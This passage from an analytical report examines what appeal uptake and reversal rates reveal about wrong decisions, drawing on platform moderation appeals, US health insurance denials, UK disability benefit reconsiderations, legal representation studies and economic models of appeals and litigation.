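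Default decisions probably also explain why platforms appear to lose so often in their own reports, which show that 85.5% of 7,770 outside decisions in the second half of 2025 went against the platform. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* suggests that stronger cases may survive to this stage, or that platforms may be too lenient when reviewing themselves. Both could be true, but the figure would be similar if users won 59% of the cases decided on the evidence and won the rest automatically. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases, and it also often had nothing to examine. Eder and colleagues report that, among the restricted-content cases in which User Rights had expected the platform to supply the content, missing information decided 66%.

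Even the 59% is a poor estimate of how often platforms get decisions wrong. Most of the reviewed cases came from people who wanted a post taken down. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech brought more than 1,000 of these cases and won 68% of them. Without their cases, the 59% would fall to about 54%. An organisation that monitors hate speech can pick clear violations and quote the rule they break, which an ordinary user often can't do.

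Selection may also explain part of the gap between Facebook's decisions and the Centre's. In the first half of 2025, when someone complained that Facebook had left a post up, Facebook removed the content in 10% of cases. Over the following year, the Centre disagreed with Facebook in 55% of the similar disputes it could review. To find out how much of the gap comes from weak internal review, the Centre would need to examine a random sample of the complaints Facebook rejected.

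A favourable decision often changes nothing on the platform. The final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in about 90% of its TikTok cases and about 13% of its cases involving Meta's platforms. Complainants finally got what they wanted in 69% of the TikTok cases and fewer than 7% of the Meta cases. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the three organisations' cases and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. These bodies' reversal rates therefore measure how often they disagree with the platform, and the share of users who get a post or account back is much smaller.

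### When the reviewers went home in 2020

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent many of their reviewers home. A large number worked for contractors and couldn't safely handle sensitive material outside the office. The companies relied more on software and warned users to expect mistakes.

YouTube chose to remove more borderline videos and put extra staff on appeals. Its worldwide figures show what happened next.

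| YouTube, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | about 166,000 | about 325,000 |
| Videos restored on appeal | about 41,000 | about 160,000 |
| Uptake rate | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Reversal rate | 25% | 49% |

Uploaders were hardly more likely to appeal than before, so YouTube restored four times as many videos mainly because it had removed almost twice as many and reviewers reversed twice the share of appealed removals. A higher reversal rate would be expected if software was removing many more acceptable videos, but extra reviewers or a more lenient standard could also have contributed to the increase.

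Facebook cut back its appeals instead. Users could still record that they disagreed with a decision, but the company told them it might not review the post again. It reported far fewer appeals for April to June, explaining that it had not always been able to offer them, and it also restored fewer posts on appeal. Both numbers would have fallen even if Facebook's software had made twice as many mistakes, because many users had no way to get those mistakes corrected. Yet someone comparing only the restored posts would have concluded that YouTube's moderation had become worse while Facebook's had improved.

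### A post restored too late

Restoring a post on appeal doesn't recover the readers it lost while it was down, whereas a disability claimant who wins at a tribunal after 37 weeks normally receives the missing payments.

Suppose a theatre announces a Friday evening performance that morning, and a filter immediately removes the post because it mistakes a costume for nudity. Suppose also that posts like this lose half of their remaining audience every six hours, as newer ones replace them in people's feeds. The post would lose about 11% of its audience if a reviewer restored it after an hour, and 94% if the reviewer restored it after 24 hours, when the performance would already be over.

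Internal review can be quick enough to help. Meta reports that the median complaint on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours in the first half of 2025, but its filing doesn't show how long the slower half took. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which is too slow to restore a post about this week's news while the news is still current. Its decision can still help if the platform also withdraws the penalty, or "strike", it recorded against the account, since several strikes can lead to a suspension.

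Delay matters less for content that people find through searches or return to for years. Trujillo and colleagues found that the median item on Pinterest, where users save images for later, was 372 days old when the platform acted against it. A suspended account keeps its value longer than most posts, but its owner may lose income and contact with friends throughout the suspension.

For people who want a post removed, the harm happens while they wait. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the organisation Vigilia Tech sent the Centre hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram. By the time of its report, the Centre had reviewed 20 of these disputes and agreed with Vigilia Tech in all of them, but several of the comments were still online. Even if Meta removes them now, most of their readers will already have seen them.

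## Finding out who does not ask for review

Official counts of reviews rarely include anything about the people who requested them. To find out whether some groups use a right to review less than others, a researcher needs a list of everyone who received an adverse decision, with characteristics such as income, age and first language, and must match each request for review to a person on that list. The researcher can then compare how often people in each group ask for review and, separately, how often decisions are reversed for those who ask.

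The insurer in the opening example refused 1,000 claims, received 100 requests for review and changed 40 decisions. Suppose it also knew its customers' incomes.

| | Lower income | Higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 400 | 600 |
| Requests for review | 20 | 80 |
| Decisions changed | 10 | 30 |
| Uptake rate | 5% | 13% |
| Reversal rate | 50% | 37.5% |
| Reversed share | 2.5% | 5% |

The poorer customers win more often when they ask for review, but their reversed share is only half as large because they ask less often. Someone who looked only at the reversal rates would think the review process favoured them, while someone who saw only the reversed shares might blame the reviewers for a gap that arises before review begins.

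A survey of the 100 people who asked for review would show that 20 of them had lower incomes, but not whether 20 is many or few given how many poorer customers were refused. If poorer customers had received 200 of the refusals instead of 400, the same 20 requests would mean they asked as often as everyone else. Comparing the 100 with the general population doesn't help, because some groups are refused more often than others. People who asked for review also can't explain why others didn't.

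The refusals have to be comparable too. If the insurer mostly refuses poorer customers' claims because a policy has lapsed, and richer customers' claims because it disputes the value of a carpet, some of the gap in how often the two groups ask for review comes from the type of refusal rather than from the customers. Researchers can adjust for this, but only for the differences between cases that the records describe.

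### 51,299 denied claims

The study closest to this design comes from American private health insurance. Michal Horný, Olivia Yu and Alex Hoagland examined 51,299 denied claims for care adults received between 2017 and 2019, and had demographic information for most of them. The claims were for preventive care, which is supposed to be free, and "shoppable" services, whose prices patients can compare in advance. Insurers handle such claims with a mix of software and staff, and the findings don't separate the two.

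Patients with household incomes below $50,000 were the least likely to have a denial contested and the least likely to have one reversed. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Patients with lower incomes less likely to have insurance claim denials overturned* (2025) reports a success rate of 48% for this group and 52% for households above $100,000. If both groups contested equally often, the poorer one would get only about 8% fewer reversals, so any large difference in the share of denials reversed has to come from how often each group contests.

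The pattern for race was different. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* reports that patients from minority groups were generally less likely than non-Hispanic white patients to contest a denial, but more likely to succeed when they or their providers did. Even so, Black and Hispanic patients got smaller reductions in their bills on average. The researchers found no link between education and contesting a denial or winning. A successful challenge saved the patient $136 on average, according to Health Exec's *Patients making under $50K are less likely to have claim denials reversed*, which also reports that women won more often than men.

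Contesting a denial in this study seems to include resubmitting the claim, which is much more common than filing a formal appeal. *Health Insurance Claim Denials* (Horný and Hoagland, 2026) reports that people with individual policies appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. About two in five denials in the earlier study came from the provider's billing mistakes or the insurer's processing errors, and a clinic can often fix a billing mistake by sending a corrected code.

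The records don't show whether the patient or the provider responded to a denial. Horný first assumed that patients drove the process, but later realised that providers often have a stronger motive, because collecting from one insurer is easier than collecting small sums from many patients. A poorer patient's denial may therefore stand because the clinic had nobody to resubmit the claim.

*Variation in medical claim denials* (Weinreb and Landon, 2026) gives an idea of how much providers could matter. It analysed 234 million claims from 2019 and compared safety-net providers (the fifth of doctors and hospitals that treat the most low-income patients by standard measures) with the rest. The table gives the share of initially denied claims, by value, that insurers eventually paid.

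| Type of claim | Safety-net providers | Other providers |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' and other professional services | 46.2% | 51.3% |
| Hospital stays | 64.0% | 70.7% |
| Hospital outpatient care | 57.8% | 50.9% |

In the first two rows, a patient's chance of a reversal was lower at the kind of provider that poorer people use, whatever the patient did. A study with data on patients' incomes but not their providers would make this look like a difference between rich and poor patients. The third row shows the opposite, so a shortage of money or staff doesn't always mean fewer reversals.

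Poorer patients contest fewer of their denials, and insurers also deny their claims more often. An earlier paper by Horný's team, *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, found that insurers denied 2.11% of claims from households with incomes under $30,000, and 1.02% from those with $100,000 or more. The rate was 1.13% for non-Hispanic white patients, 2.04% for Black patients, 2.44% for Hispanic patients and 2.72% for Asian patients.

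### Why two studies disagree about race

For *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024), Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, surveyed 1,340 US adults about coverage denials instead of using claims records. She also conducted 110 interviews with patients, doctors and former insurance executives. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It* reports that the likelihood of appealing fell by 3 percentage points for each $25,000 less in annual household income, so someone on $25,000 was 9 points less likely to appeal than someone on $100,000. Just over half of the patients who appealed won.

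Yaver's findings agree with Horný's on income and uptake. They seem to conflict on race, because Black patients on Medicaid were less likely than others to win the appeals they made.

The two studies looked at different people, since everyone in Horný's data had private insurance. They also looked at different disputes. Yaver's respondents described denials of all kinds, including refusals to approve treatment in advance, where a patient may have to prove medical need. Many of the denials in Horný's data came from clerical errors, which a provider's billing office can correct without arguing about medicine.

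Differences in which denials patients contest could give minority patients a higher success rate even if reviewers treated everyone identically. Suppose two groups each receive 100 denials. In each group, 20 denials contain an obvious mistake that reviewers always correct, and reviewers would reverse a quarter of the other 80. The first group contests all 20 obvious mistakes and 40 of the doubtful denials, and wins 30 of 60, or 50%. The second contests 12 obvious mistakes and eight doubtful denials, and wins 14 of 20, or 70%. The second group has a higher reversal rate but less than half as many reversals. Horný and colleagues similarly suggest that some minority patients may have contested only denials that were plainly wrong.

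Yaver's result on race is also less certain than the one on income. About 36% of respondents, or roughly 480 people, had experienced a denial, and only some of them appealed, so very few Black Medicaid patients must have had an appeal to report. Respondents may also misremember the denial or its outcome. Claims records avoid that problem, but they can't show why a patient didn't appeal.

Sources also disagree about who receives denials. In *Health insurers deny care across the board* (Center for Health Journalism, 2026), an interview about her 2026 book, Yaver said she had found only modest differences between groups, and that richer people can get more denials because they use more care. This is compatible with Horný's figures, because a household that makes 40 claims a year and has 1% denied is more likely to get a denial than one that makes ten and has 2% denied.

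### Reasons for not asking

Many people don't know they have the right. In a KFF survey, 69% of insured Americans with a denied claim did not know whether they could appeal (Pollitz, Pestaina and colleagues, 2023, *Consumer Survey Highlights Problems with Denied Health Insurance Claims*). Yet 84% had done something about their biggest insurance problem, such as phoning the insurer or asking a doctor for help, and 15% had filed a formal appeal. Many people evidently complain without finding the procedure that would require someone to reconsider the decision.

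Two years later, Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* found that about half of privately insured adults who reported a denial in their household said they had appealed. Some of the difference from KFF's 15% probably comes from what people call an appeal, since some may count a phone call or a doctor's second letter. Those who had not appealed often doubted that they had the right, didn't know whom to contact, or thought it would make no difference.

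People can miss or struggle to understand their right to review even when a letter explains it. DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) reports interviews with 37 people who had claimed Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the British disability benefit. Of these, 17 had asked for reconsideration and 20 had not. The researchers chose people from both groups, so these numbers don't measure uptake. The decision letter explains how to dispute the result, but some of those who had not asked couldn't remember reading about it. Others understood the letter only after several readings or with help from friends, relatives or a charity. In Connecticut, more people reached the state's insurance assistance office after insurers had to put a plain-language notice about it on the front page of every denial, which suggests that position and wording matter.

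Expecting to lose may be an even more common reason for not asking for review than lack of knowledge. In *Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills* (Duffy, Frasco and Trish, 2024), 203 of 1,135 US adults reported a medical bill that their household disagreed with or couldn't afford. In 67 of those cases nobody contacted the billing office, and 86% of these respondents said one reason was that it wouldn't change the bill. Only 4% didn't know how to get in touch, though phoning a billing office is simpler than using a formal right of appeal. Yaver found that patients who underestimated how often appeals succeed were less likely to appeal.

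PIP claimants who expect little from reconsideration are being realistic, since DWP seldom changes its initial decisions at that stage. But those who give up for that reason also lose the chance to appeal to the tribunal, where most claimants win.

Exhaustion stops others from asking for review, including some PIP claimants who disagreed with the decision. One who had received zero points expected a challenge to be harder than the application: "If you challenge something, it's a fight." Claimants who did ask for reconsideration described waiting on the phone for an hour and 45 minutes, and going to work while ill to print a form, but nobody knows how many others gave up while waiting on the phone.

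Lack of time probably explains part of the income gap as well. About a quarter of the people in Duffy's survey who didn't contact the billing office said they had no time. Horný suspects that people in low-paid jobs can't spend hours on the phone during the workday, though this can't be tested with the claims data.

A PIP claimant with a small award may avoid asking for review for fear of losing it, because DWP looks at the whole case again. This fear doesn't come up in the 37 interviews, but that is only weak evidence against it, because just seven of the interviewees had an award and had not challenged it. There is some evidence of similar fears in American health care. In Duffy's survey, seven of the 67 people whose households did not complain worried that a complaint would harm their future care. A man in one of the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups paid for a denied laboratory test because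 he was afraid of damaging his credit record.

Language problems can give people a reason to challenge a decision and also make it harder to do so. One PIP claimant's interpreter was cut off 20 minutes into the assessment, and the health professional then ran out of time for questions. That claimant asked for reconsideration. Claimants with limited English relied on phone translation apps or relatives to read the decision letter and deal with calls. Interviews with claimants like these are likely to miss people who never understood from the letter that they had been refused and could dispute it.

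In Duffy's survey, extroverts were also more likely to contact the billing office, and agreeable people were less likely. Horný's finding of no link with education deserves more weight than Duffy's result, which appears to contradict it. Duffy's estimated chance of making contact was 20% for people without a high school diploma and over 60% for everyone else, but only seven people with a problematic bill had no diploma.

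### What a representative changes

Simple comparisons of people with and without a representative are misleading because representatives choose their cases. In US Social Security disability claims, representatives normally receive nothing if the claimant loses. If the claimant wins, they normally receive a quarter of the back payments, up to a limit that was $6,000 in the early 2010s.

Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2023) worked around this problem in *Legal Representation in Disability Claims*. Judges' approval rates at disability hearings fell from 79% in 2008 to 55% in 2017, which cost law firms a lot of their income from appeals. Some firms responded by representing people making a first application. Applicants were therefore more likely to have a representative if they lived where these firms had handled a large share of the hearings, which should have been unrelated to the strength of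 their own case. The researchers used this variation between places and months to estimate the effect of representation on people who would get it in one area but not in another. They used about 7.4 million applications from 2010 to 2014, all of which human examiners decided.

For these applicants, having a representative from the start raised the chance of an award at the first decision by 23 percentage points, compared with an average of 32%. It also reduced the chance of an appeal by 45 percentage points and shortened the whole process by 316 days. The share who eventually got benefits did not detectably change. Representatives seem mainly to have obtained awards earlier for people who would otherwise have had to win them on appeal, often by showing that a mental illness met the criteria in the agency's list of conditions that qualify automatically. The estimated fall in appeals is less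 certain than the other results because Hoynes and colleagues put it at 60 points in a 2021 version of the paper.

A low uptake rate can be a good sign. If one region has fewer appeals than another, its claimants may be more discouraged, or they may have had better help with their applications. The number of appeals alone doesn't show which is true.

Representation may also affect who wins. *SSA Disability Decision Making* (2003), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, analysed hearings from 1997 to 2000 and adjusted for medical severity, age and work history. Black and white claimants with attorneys were equally likely to win, but Black claimants without attorneys were significantly less likely to win than white claimants without them. Claimants who needed a translator and those on low incomes also did worse. The GAO could not tell whether bias or unrecorded differences in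 the evidence explained these gaps. Attorneys may also have selected stronger cases, and the hearings took place more than 25 years ago.

In the best-known immigration study, Ingrid Eagly and Steven Shafer examined over 1.2 million US deportation cases decided between 2007 and 2012. Only 37% of the immigrants had a lawyer, and only 14% of those in detention did. Among people in similar situations, the odds of applying for permission to stay were 15 times higher for those with a lawyer, and the odds of getting it were five and a half times higher. The difference in applications is more relevant here because it suggests that many people without lawyers never made a claim.

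Lawyers prefer winnable cases, which could account for some of this. A New York scheme reduced the effect of that preference by offering a public defender to almost every detained immigrant at one court who couldn't afford a lawyer. In 2017 the Vera Institute of Justice, a research organisation that helped run the scheme, estimated that 48% of the scheme's clients would win, compared with 4% of unrepresented people at the same court before it began. The 48% was partly projected because many cases were still open. These were also first hearings, so the results are better evidence of the value of a lawyer in general than of a lawyer's effect on requests for review.

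### Banks, platforms and missing demographics

Almost nobody has been able to link complaints about financial firms to a full list of the people with reason to complain. Devesh Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, came close in a study published in 2020. Raval used customer records from companies that regulators had taken to court for deceiving consumers, and compared where the victims lived with where complaints about the same companies came from. Areas with large Black or Hispanic populations produced fewer complaints per victim. Counting complaints alone could therefore understate the harm in badly affected neighbourhoods.

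Raval studied victims of deception rather than refused borrowers, and had data on the victims' neighbourhoods but not on their own race or income. Data on refused borrowers are even more limited. The CFPB's public complaints database marks complaints from older people and members of the armed forces, but doesn't include race or income. US mortgage data include the race, sex and income of most refused applicants, but not requests for reconsideration.

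Software makes most first decisions in content moderation, and the available figures on appeals mostly describe where appellants live. Meta's Oversight Board is an independent body that reviews some of the company's decisions. Nearly half of the appeals it received in its first nine months of accepting them came from the United States and Canada. About 2% came from Central and South Asia, a region that includes India, the country with the most Facebook users. The Board doubted that this distribution reflected where the problems were. But without the number of removals in each region, nobody outside Meta can calculate an uptake rate for India or the United States.

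Comparing people who appeal with all users would not reliably show which groups forgo review. In a 2021 study by Oliver Haimson and colleagues, politically conservative, transgender and Black users in the United States reported more removals than others. If these groups appeal more, it may be because they have more removals to appeal. No published study appears to link a platform's full list of removals to both users' appeals and their age, sex, race or income. Platforms often don't collect race or income, but they know each user's country, language and stated age, so they could publish how often users in each group appeal removals.

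Immigration departments are better placed because their application forms already include nationality, age and sex. Yet no one appears to have published uptake rates by these characteristics for British administrative reviews, and the main review unit's hand-filled spreadsheets would make them hard to calculate. DWP knows the age, condition and postcode of everyone it refuses PIP, and which of them asked for reconsideration. American disability files also record education and literacy in English, so they could support a study like Horný's, but the agency cut back its collection of race data after 1990. In 2003 the GAO reported that the agency had decided to start collecting such data again.

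### Do silent people accept the decision?

Yaver told Pitt Public Health that insurers often argue denials are acceptable because patients can appeal. If most patients don't appeal, this defence also depends on assuming that they accept the decision or have weak cases. A patient may accept a denial that was wrong, so acceptance doesn't show that the case was weak.

Acceptance is clearly part of the explanation for PIP. Some interviewees thought that their award was fair, and others had never expected to qualify. In American health insurance it explains much less, given that 84% of people with denied claims in KFF's survey had tried to solve their biggest insurance problem. (The biggest problem was not necessarily the denial, so the true figure for denials may be lower.)

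Some people also accept a refusal for doubtful reasons. One PIP claimant who scored zero points saw no reason to send more evidence because the refusal letter said DWP had already considered all the medical letters. But DWP can read every letter and still misjudge what someone can do. People who believe they don't qualify can also be wrong, since the rules are complicated and a refusal tends to reinforce that belief.

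It is harder to test whether people who stay silent have weak cases. In Duffy's survey, 25 of the 37 people who contacted the billing office about a suspected mistake got the bill corrected, or 74% after weighting. That rate can't be applied to all 67 people who stayed silent, because only nine of them suspected a mistake, while 37 said they couldn't afford the bill. Among people who contacted the office because they couldn't afford the bill, about half received financial aid or had the bill reduced or cancelled, and another quarter got a payment plan. The numbers are small, and the people who made contact may have had better prospects. Still, most of those who couldn't afford the bill and made contact got some help, so the people who stayed silent seem to have been too pessimistic.

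*Addressing Financial Barriers to Health Care*, a study of low-income insured people in New York City, reports that advocates resolved 81% of 22 service denials. In one case, an insurer had refused a special prosthetic for knee surgery because the provider had used the wrong billing code. An advocate spotted the error, and the patient got her operation. Her case was strong, but she could easily have mistaken the refusal for a medical judgment. These clients had found an advocate, however, so they may not resemble people who got no help.

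The best evidence for the opposite view comes from the American disability study. Early representation led to 45 fewer appeals per 100 applicants but only 23 more first awards, so at least 22 of those applicants must have been refused and not appealed, though they would have appealed without a representative. Since the total number of awards didn't detectably change, most of the abandoned appeals were probably weak. Some applicants may have stopped because their representatives saw too little money in continuing, but someone had at least looked at their cases first. A person who gives up because of a confusing letter or a long phone queue has had no such advice, so there is much less reason to assume that their case was weak.

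## Working out what a reversal rate says about unchallenged decisions

When reviewers reverse 80% of the refusals that people challenge, it is tempting to conclude that most unchallenged refusals are wrong too. A little algebra shows what else one would have to know. Suppose every adverse decision is either wrong or right, and call any request for review an appeal. Five numbers then describe the whole process:

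- *e* is the share of adverse decisions that are wrong.
- *a* is the chance that someone appeals a wrong decision, and *b* is the chance that someone appeals a right one.
- *s* is the chance that review reverses a wrong decision, and *f* is the chance that it reverses a right one.

The rates from the start of the report follow from these:

- Uptake rate = *ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*
- Reversed share = *eas* + (1 − *e*)*bf*
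- Reversal rate = reversed share ÷ uptake rate
- Correction rate = *as*

The correction rate is the simplest measure because review corrects a wrong decision only if someone appeals it and the reviewer then reverses it. But most organisations publish at most an uptake rate and a reversal rate, which give two equations for five unknowns. The two invented agencies below publish identical figures. In both, reviewers reverse 90% of the wrong refusals they see and 10% of the right ones.

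| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 60 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 60 | 60 |
| Appeals against right refusals | 40 | 40 |
| Reversals | 54 + 4 | 54 + 4 |
| Uptake rate | 10% | 10% |
| Reversal rate | 58% | 58% |
| Correction rate | 27% | 90% |

Reviewers in both agencies see the same 100 files. Agency A made 140 more mistakes than Agency B, all affecting people who never appealed.

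### What fits the Medicare Advantage figures

According to KFF's figures, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 9.3% of their denials in 2024 (11.5% were appealed, and 80.7% of those were reversed). How much software helps the insurers' staff is unknown. If review is perfect, so that *s* is 100% and *f* is zero, then every reversed denial was wrong and the correction rate is 9.3% divided by *e*.

| Share of denials that are wrong | Correction rate | Chance that someone appeals a right denial |
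|---|---|---|
| 9.3% | 100% | 2.4% |
| 30% | 31% | 3.2% |
| 60% | 15% | 5.5% |
| 80.7% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

An insurer that points to its appeals process as proof that mistakes get fixed assumes something close to the top row, where every patient with a wrong denial appeals. That is hard to believe when most insured Americans with a denied claim did not know whether they could appeal. A critic who applies the 80.7% to all denials assumes the bottom row, where people are no more likely to appeal a wrong denial than a right one. The figures are also consistent with even higher error rates, up to about 98%.

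If review is imperfect, the error rate could also be below 9.3%. Suppose only 5% of denials are wrong, people appeal correct and wrong denials equally often, and on appeal insurers reverse all the wrong denials and 80% of the correct ones. The published figures would be almost the same, and the correction rate would be 11.5%.

### High and low reversal rates

A high reversal rate can come from poor first decisions, which raise *e*, or from well-chosen appeals, where *a* is much larger than *b*. An experienced hospital billing office that appeals only when it expects to win will produce a high rate even if the insurer seldom makes mistakes.

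When an appeal includes new evidence, whether the original decision was wrong can depend on how "wrong" is defined. Suppose a doctor requests a scan but forgets to attach the notes that show why the patient needs it. The insurer refuses, the doctor sends the notes, and the insurer approves the scan. If "wrong" means wrong given the file the insurer had, the refusal was right and its reversal raises *f*. If it means that the patient was entitled to the scan, the refusal was wrong and counts towards *e*. Either definition is reasonable, but people who use different ones will disagree about the error rate even when they agree about the facts of every case.

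A lenient reviewer also raises *f*. An insurer may pay a $100 claim on appeal because arguing about it would cost more.

A low reversal rate may mean that first decisions are accurate, or that reviewers rarely change their colleagues' decisions. Suppose two agencies each reverse ten of 100 appealed refusals, but one made ten wrong refusals and reversed them all, while the other made 50 and reversed only ten of them. Someone has to reread the files to tell these agencies apart. Inspectors who reread 140 British immigration reviews found that reviewers had reversed seven of 18 wrong refusals, so *s* was about 39%. A low rate can also result from many hopeless appeals, which people may file when, for example, an appeal lets them stay in the country until it ends.

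### Shavell: people who lose know something

In the standard economic case for appeals, *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Steven Shavell (1995) argued that appeals let society use what the losing side knows about mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong and only those 50 people appeal, a reviewer can correct every error by reading 50 files instead of all 1,000. This also explains why the person who lost gets to start an appeal, instead of a higher tribunal choosing which cases to reopen.

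The argument depends on strong assumptions. Chopard, Marion and Roussey (2014), in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?*, describe two of them, that people know whether the decision was wrong and that the reviewer is more accurate than the original decision-maker. Since appealing takes time and money, people who know the decision was right then have no reason to appeal. In the model above, *b* is then zero and the reversal rate equals *s*.

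*On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2009) reports that about three-quarters of US appeals fail. If only victims of mistakes appealed, higher courts would be missing three-quarters of the errors they review. More likely, many people appeal correct decisions, either because they misjudge their case or because a small chance of winning is worth the cost.

Medicare Advantage departs from Shavell's assumptions in the opposite direction. Insurers reversed 95% of appealed denials for stays in skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, yet nobody appealed 82% of the denials. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $11,592 for such a stay in 2018, so a 95% chance of winning should be worth far more than the trouble of appealing. Some patients will have accepted cheaper care at home. But if most people had known their chances, many more would surely have appealed, including some with weak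 cases.

Another disputed assumption is that the reviewer learns nothing from the fact that someone appealed. If only people with wrong decisions appeal, a reviewer could reverse every decision without reading the file. Edward Schwartz criticised the model on this point, and Shavell (1996) defended it in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*. Chopard and colleagues quote the 1995 article's reason, which is that if reviewers reversed everything, people with right decisions would appeal too, and an appeal would no longer be a sign of a mistake.

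Appeals may also prevent errors, which makes low uptake harder to interpret. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, models an official who wants to depart from the correct decision without prompting an appeal. Suppose a claimant is entitled to £2,000, and appealing would cost her £150 in time and trouble. An official who wants to save money can pay her £1,850, because she would gain nothing by appealing. If the official can predict exactly when people will appeal, nobody appeals. The threat of appeal has then prevented underpayments of more than £150, but each claimant may still be £150 short, and an uptake rate of zero would reveal neither fact.

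Chopard and colleagues argue that appeals can also make first decisions worse. In their model of criminal courts, a judge cares about the harm a mistake does and the embarrassment of a reversal. Suppose the judge gives the harm a weight of 10 and the embarrassment a weight of 4. Without appeals, the judge's loss from each mistake is 10. If appeals correct half of all mistakes, the average loss falls to 7 (half of 10 plus half of 4), so the judge has less reason to take care. If the embarrassment had a weight of 16, the average loss would rise to 13, and the judge would have more reason to take care. The full model also allows for effects on crime, but this change in the judge's incentive is the main reason *e* can rise or fall when people gain a right to appeal.

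### Priest and Klein: which disputes people fight

Lawsuits pose a similar problem, because most never reach trial. The best-known theory of which ones do comes from *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984). In its model, accidents fall along a line according to how careless the defendant was, and the defendant is liable beyond some point. Both sides know where that point is, but each has to estimate where the case falls and may be slightly off.

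A plaintiff and defendant go to trial only if the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant about the plaintiff's chances. The gap between their estimates must exceed the extra cost of a trial over a settlement, divided by the sum at stake. If a trial costs the two sides $20,000 more in total than settling a $100,000 dispute, the gap must exceed 20 percentage points.

When a case is close to the threshold for liability, a small disagreement about the facts produces a big gap between the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning. In an example from Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, the plaintiff puts that chance at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%. In a much weaker case, the same disagreement produces estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, and the parties settle. Trials therefore consist mostly of close cases. As both sides' estimates become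 more accurate, plaintiffs' success rate at trial approaches 50%, regardless of how many of the original claims were strong or weak.

This result holds only if both sides have the same amount at stake, are equally good at judging the case, and settle whenever a settlement would benefit both. A refused claimant and a benefits agency rarely meet these conditions. They usually don't negotiate, and the agency knows its own rules much better. The nearest equivalent to settlement is an agency conceding an appeal before the hearing, as DWP often does with disability benefits. If DWP conceded every clear mistake and claimants with hopeless cases gave up, the tribunal would hear mostly close cases and overturn about half of them. The tribunal overturns about two-thirds of the PIP decisions it hears, so either DWP is defending many weak decisions or claimants bring evidence DWP had not seen.

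Klerman and Lee conclude that the 50% prediction has only modest support, but that Priest and Klein were right that tried cases are not a random sample. Two of the studies they discuss found selection in opposite directions. Among American medical malpractice claims, 10% of those in which experts judged that the doctor had made an error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others, so weaker claims were more likely to be tried. In thirteenth-century England, judges began taking jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had settled. Juries found the defendant guilty in 82% of the unsettled cases and 37% of the settled ones, so stronger cases were less likely to settle. A third study, of New York injury cases, found little or no selection. Without evidence, we can't assume that unchallenged decisions are better or worse than challenged ones.

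Priest and Klein also believed that nothing about the underlying cases can be inferred from win rates. Klerman and Lee reject this because changes in win rates can be informative under plausible assumptions. In Medicare Advantage, for example, KFF found that people appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and insurers reversed 81.6% of those, or 6.1% of all denials. By 2024, people appealed 11.5% of denials and insurers reversed 9.3% of all denials. If denials otherwise stayed the same, the additional appeals succeeded about 79% of the time. This suggests that insurers would have reversed many of the denials that nobody appealed in 2019. The evidence is weak, though, because insurers also increased their denial rate from 5.7% to 7.7% of requests, and the newer denials may have been easier to reverse.

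### What a random audit can settle

An auditor can estimate *e* by rejudging a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone appealed them. The French insurer refused 1,000 claims and reversed 40 of the 100 refusals that customers challenged. Suppose those 40 were the only wrong ones among the 100, and an auditor rereads a random 100 of the other 900 refusals and finds eight wrong. That would mean about 72 wrong refusals among the 900, or 112 in total, so review corrected about 36% of the errors. With such a small sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 52%, but that is still a narrower range than the 4% to 100% possible from the appeal figures alone.

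HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) is an audit of this kind. The inspector general had experts examine 247 denied requests for care, randomly sampled from the denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Specialists in Medicare's coverage rules checked the files, and physicians judged medical need where necessary. One physician could decide that a denial was justified, but a finding that the patient needed the care required agreement from a panel of three. The audit was therefore more likely to undercount wrong denials than to overcount them.

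It found that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. One insurer had refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such limit, and the physicians found that the patient couldn't walk safely with only a cane.

The audit estimated that the 15 insurers wrongly denied 1,631 requests that week, an error rate of 13.3%, and reversed 343 of those denials within three months, a correction rate of about 21%. Using the 2019 reversal rate of 81.6% as the error rate would have overstated the audit's estimate sixfold. Counting only reversed denials as mistakes would have given an error rate of 6.1%, less than half the estimate. Dividing 6.1% by 13.3% would have overstated the correction rate, at 46%.

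The two estimates differ because insurers also reversed denials that the auditors would have judged correct. Combining the audit with the appeal figures gives rough values for all five unknowns.

| | Estimate for 2019 |
|---|---|
| *e*, share of denials that were wrong | 13% |
| *a*, chance that someone appealed a wrong denial | 21% |
| *b*, chance that someone appealed a right denial | 5% |
| *s*, chance that insurers reversed a wrong denial on appeal | about 100% |
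| *f*, chance that insurers reversed a right denial on appeal | 70% |

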